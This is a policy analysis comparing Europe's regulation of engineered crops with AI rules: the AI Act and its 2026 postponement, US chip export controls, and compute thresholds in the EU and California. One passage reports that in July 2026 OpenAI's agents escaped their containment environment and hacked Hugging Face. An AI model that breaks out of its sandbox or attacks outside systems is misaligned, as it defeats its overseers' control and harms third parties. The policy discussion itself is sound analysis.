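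The EU would find it harder to keep out an AI product than an engineered crop. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location reportedly rose by 400 percent. Foreign pressure is also stronger, because the United States now objects to Europe's rules themselves, whereas in the crop dispute it cared mainly about grain exports. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* reports that the American National Security Strategy attacked Europe's "regulatory suffocation", and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen insisted Europe would set its own standards. Whether that resolve lasts depends partly on the early record of the EU's AI Act.

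The record on changing what others build is more mixed. European and Asian buyers helped stop glyphosate-tolerant wheat in North Dakota, and approval costs kept engineered minor crops off the market, but maize and soybean companies continued with the same traits. AI companies can separate their markets much more easily than wheat farmers who share grain elevators, because they can offer one version of a product in Paris and another in Chicago.

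AI training is harder to separate by market, because a company usually trains a large model once and then adapts it. A rule about training data or testing before release could therefore affect every version the company sells, while a rule about how a finished product may be used would affect only the European version. Any influence Europe has over what American companies build probably comes from rules about training and testing, and only as long as the European market is worth more to those companies than the cost of complying.

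The crop record also suggests how AI developers might respond to regulation. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, describes the approach to genome editing as regulating applications of the technology rather than the technology itself. Microsoft sells AI and has reason to like this approach, because it leaves general models unregulated. The EU's crop law regulated the technique, and breeders avoided it by producing the same traits with other techniques. A limit on computing power would similarly reward developers for reaching the same capability with less of it. Rules on techniques can therefore redirect research without removing the capability that worried legislators.

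The history of engineered crops provides almost no evidence on whether leading countries can limit a technology together, because Europe and the United States never tried a joint limit.

Nuclear weapons are a better source of evidence. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Only ten have ever built them, as Vermeer notes, although dozens could have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI computing power, because they combine legal commitments with inspections. Inspectors can count uranium and warheads, but an AI model is a file, so any equivalent for AI would have to rely on chips and data centres.

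*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from nuclear history. One lesson is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in a single country's lead. Another is that a new and frightening technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most still fail. The nuclear powers agreed to limits after they had built their own arsenals, so their example offers little support for the idea that a capability can be stopped before it is developed.

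Genetic engineering has one relevant episode, from before engineered crops existed. In the early 1970s scientists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, and a committee of leading researchers asked laboratories everywhere to suspend some gene-transfer experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, then met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on the precautions under which work could resume. Their agreement made the research safer and delayed it by a few years at most, but did not change its direction.

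Later attempts went less well. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, in breach of Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Some scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, but many leading colleagues thought it unnecessary. According to Vermeer, the 1970s pause worked because the researchers were few, the questions were mostly technical and everyone accepted that the risks were real. AI has many more developers, far more money at stake and no such agreement about its risks.

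## Early evidence from AI rules and chip controls

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots have applied only since August 2025. One year of data can show whether Europe is using the technology, where people develop it and which products arrive late, but not whether the rules will last or whether companies will adapt to them. The United States has tried a different approach, restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. This limits an input that AI developers need, but not what they can build with the chips they have.

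### Use and development on both sides of the Atlantic

European companies use AI about as much as American ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share at about 10 percent in the autumn of 2025, and about 18 percent once the bureau reworded the question to cover any business function. The American survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, so these figures don't establish which region uses AI more.

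Evidence is mixed on whether personal use of generative AI is lower in Europe than in the United States. Eurostat found that a third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, while an American survey that August put the share at 55 percent of adults aged 18 to 64. Microsoft used data from its own products to estimate that 44 percent of working-age people in France and 28 percent in the United States used generative AI in the second half of the year. Europe could be somewhat behind or somewhat ahead, whereas the United States plants engineered crops on more than a thousand times as much land as the EU.

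AI use also varies widely within the EU. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5 percent of Romanian firms, though both countries are under the same AI Act. So far, wealth, company size and digital skills have evidently affected adoption much more than the law has.

Europe already trailed in AI development when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors in 2020 put $23.6 billion into AI companies in the United States, $9.9 billion in China and $1.9 billion in Britain, which ranked third, ahead of every EU country. Google had bought DeepMind, Europe's best-known AI laboratory, in 2014.

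The American lead over Britain in AI investment has since doubled, from about 12 to 1 to about 24 to 1. American investment reached $109 billion in 2024, and British investment reached $4.5 billion. The AI Act is an unlikely cause, because Britain had left the EU by then and the Act does not govern British start-ups at home.

Counts of leading models look worse for Europe. The AI Index counted 21 notable models from EU institutions and 61 from the United States in 2023. In 2024 it counted three from all of Europe and 40 from the United States. Europe's steep one-year fall probably partly reflects how the compilers decide what is notable, and it came before the Act's rules for models applied. Companies may have held back in anticipation, as some seed companies did in the 1990s, but nobody has found evidence comparable to the cancelled field trials.

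The evidence on whether regulation drives AI staff out of Europe is mostly argument. Gardels, in *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, reports a debate in which the design theorist Benjamin Bratton claims that regulation and "paralysis by consensus" gave European talent an incentive to leave. Francesca Bria, Barcelona's former chief technology officer, answers that Europe's problem is dependence on American infrastructure, since Europeans own only 4 percent of the world's cloud capacity. Neither claim shows how many researchers left because of the law. Some researchers left American-owned companies for a European one. The founders of Mistral, a French company that Gardels names as an exception to Europe's weakness, left Meta and DeepMind in 2023 to build models in Paris while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act.

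### Products that reached Europe late

AI companies have repeatedly released products in Europe after other markets. These are some of the clearest cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason the company gave | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | Missing from a launch in 180 countries in May 2023; arrived in July | Talks with privacy regulators | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta halted the launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | The Irish regulator's request not to train on Europeans' posts | GDPR |
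| Llama 3.2 models that read images | Meta's licence of September 2024 excluded EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the American launch | Opening the system to rivals could weaken privacy and security | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation through Apple's earphones | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | Extra engineering to comply | Digital Markets Act |

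The GDPR is the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. Neither was written for AI, and the AI Act caused none of these delays.

Meta and Apple were both campaigning against the laws they blamed, so their stated reasons deserve some skepticism. Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish anywhere until the update that brought it to European iPhones, so most Europeans would have waited for a version in their own language even without the Digital Markets Act.

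Nearly all of these cases are delays, and they are short compared with those for crops. Llama is the exception, since Meta repeated the exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in 2025. But the licence let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built on the models, so European start-ups lost a free component while consumers might not have noticed. Spanish farmers were in a similar position, since they could buy engineered feed but had little choice of engineered seed.

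### What the AI Act requires and what the EU postponed

Any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches, and developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

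A voluntary code published in July 2025 sets out one way of meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the law, so it is weak evidence of whether the duties were burdensome.

The rest of the Act regulates uses of AI. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. The EU postponed those rules before they took effect. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split off the AI part and fast-tracked it to meet the deadline of 2 August 2026. They signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July as Regulation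 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT.

| Obligation | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for most duties |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
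| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans | – | 2 December 2026 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the Omnibus kept the Act's risk-based approach and mainly changed deadlines.

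The EU took eight years to change its rules after the 2018 ruling on gene editing, but under eight months to postpone its rules on high-risk AI. Foreign pressure may help explain the difference. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, the legal scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the decision to revise the Act. They defend revising the rules, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about AI to get them right at the first attempt, and warn that rules usually persist even when evidence suggests changing them. The competition-dependent thesis predicts retreats like this postponement. But European companies and governments were also unprepared for the original date, and the legislature added new bans, which suggests it was still willing to regulate.

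One of those bans covers generating sexual images of people without their consent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is the nearest AI counterpart to the EU's decision to deny herbicide-tolerant plants the lighter rules for gene editing, because legislators prohibited one thing the technology can do, whatever the method. The ban took effect only on 2 December, so there is no evidence yet of how companies will respond. They could comply by filtering requests and outputs, without changing how they train a model.

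### Whether any company changed what it trains

Regulation has changed some of the data that companies use to train AI models. In August 2024 the Irish privacy regulator took the social network X to court for training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. X stopped, and in September it agreed to permanently stop using the posts it had collected that summer. Meta delayed training on European posts for about a year, then began in May 2025 after giving users a way to object. Both companies kept developing the same kind of model. Europeans' posts were a small part of the text available to them, so the restrictions probably did not make either company's model noticeably less capable.

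American state laws require even less. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that companies know most about the risks, so the law lets them choose their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows officials to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and finds that all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can comply with all three and still train the model it had planned, though having to publish the risks might make it reconsider.

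The clearest change to training was voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January and is meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

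The six-week wait is a delay in the strict sense, since the company still intends to train the model. Amodei considers it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down without its position collapsing at once, which is hard to explain under the strong determinist thesis. However, any damage to its position may not be visible until rivals release their next models.

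In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The last two would regulate development directly, which neither the AI Act nor the Californian law does. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. His company, Anthropic, would gain if its competitors had to adopt practices it already follows, but a rule that slows the leading companies would also reduce its lead.

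### Controlling the chips

American export controls target chips, which AI developers cannot easily do without. The best estimate of the controls' effect comes from the research group Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the computers inside could use up to 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

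The researchers estimated that the site has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. They know of only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Comparing the largest sites does not measure whole countries, but chip supply shows a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. It attributes Huawei's limited ability to scale up to the controls and considers the company unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese chip makers were already behind before 2022, so policy did not cause the whole gap. The controls matter because they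 block the usual ways to catch up, which are buying Nvidia's best chips and buying the machines needed to make equally good ones.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in chips would suggest. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, describes a lead that is growing from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a gap of up to nine months. These are judgements, and Amodei supports the controls and competes with the Chinese companies. However, all three put the gap between models in months, despite a fourteenfold difference between the two countries' largest data centres.

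Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies get around the controls. Parekh lists three ways they have used American technology: smuggled chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Rented chips alone supply more computing power than any site in China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about 12 times the capacity at Horinger. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against all three routes, so the forecast for 2027 may already be too high.

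Efficiency explains more. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which in the company's own tests performed about as well as GPT-4o, an American model seven months older. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 export-grade Nvidia chips, using roughly 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Chip scarcity probably encouraged this efficiency, but every company wants cheaper training, and DeepSeek might have made the same improvements with plentiful chips.

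Chinese developers are also replacing the restricted chips. Chinese cloud companies have offered DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips since early 2025. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, but this is still a sign of redirection in hardware, since American policy gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop and buy Huawei's chips. The models running on them do the same things as American models, so the controls have so far changed Chinese AI's pace and chip suppliers more than its capabilities.

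### Thresholds based on training compute

Both the EU and California use the amount of computation in training to decide which models deserve the closest attention.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Pretraining, making synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before release | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
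| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model"; the full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Models below it | The Commission can still designate one | Outside the definition |

The EU and California count operations differently, which can matter as much as their different thresholds. Generating one word-fragment of text takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 500 billion active parameters therefore needs about 10¹² operations per fragment, and 10¹³ fragments of synthetic training text would take 10²⁵ operations. The EU's method counts those operations, so a small model trained on that text would reach the EU threshold before its training began. California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

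Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a further remark that many models used "considerably less" and reports that the figure includes training after pretraining. Whether it also includes synthetic data is unclear, so the EU's count for the same models could be higher.

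California's threshold therefore misses models that lawmakers would presumably have wanted to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the law unable to cover the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the hack below the law's reporting threshold, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now regrets the narrower bill. The governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter one in 2024.

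OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The most efficient developer is most likely to stay below a compute threshold and escape regulation, much as Scotts' bluegrass escaped review. But developers save computation because it is expensive, and none is known to have trained a smaller model to stay under a threshold.

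A limit on single training runs also covers very little of what a company does with its computers. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or some $140 million at $2 an hour. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. The run would cost about a third of one percent of that. Most of the rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other training.

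At that rate, the Horinger site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, or in three to 12 weeks across Epoch AI's range of estimates. Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice, and the site has other users. Even so, chip controls have not kept China from having enough domestic hardware to train a model of the size that put Claude at the frontier in 2026, provided its engineers can match Anthropic's methods. Colossus 2 could complete the same run in under three days, which leaves far more room for failed experiments.

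Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors monitor every large cluster of chips but let research on training methods circulate freely. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same discussion that the strongest models still need more computing power. If one of Anthropic's leading models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶, and its successors would take more. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses. The disagreement depends on how quickly training methods improve compared with how quickly governments can lower the size at which clusters are monitored.

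Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to compute thresholds for a different reason. General-purpose models have so many uses that their only common features are technical ones such as size and computation. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, which depends on what people do with the model. The researchers recommend regulating uses and impacts, and using technical proxies sparingly. This is a good argument against judging a model's danger by its computation alone, but a weaker one against using computation to decide who must carry out tests. Regulators have to make that decision before the test results are known, and developers can roughly predict how much computation they will use.

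Two alternatives would track what models can do more closely. McCandlish suggests that rules should also consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not measure gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.
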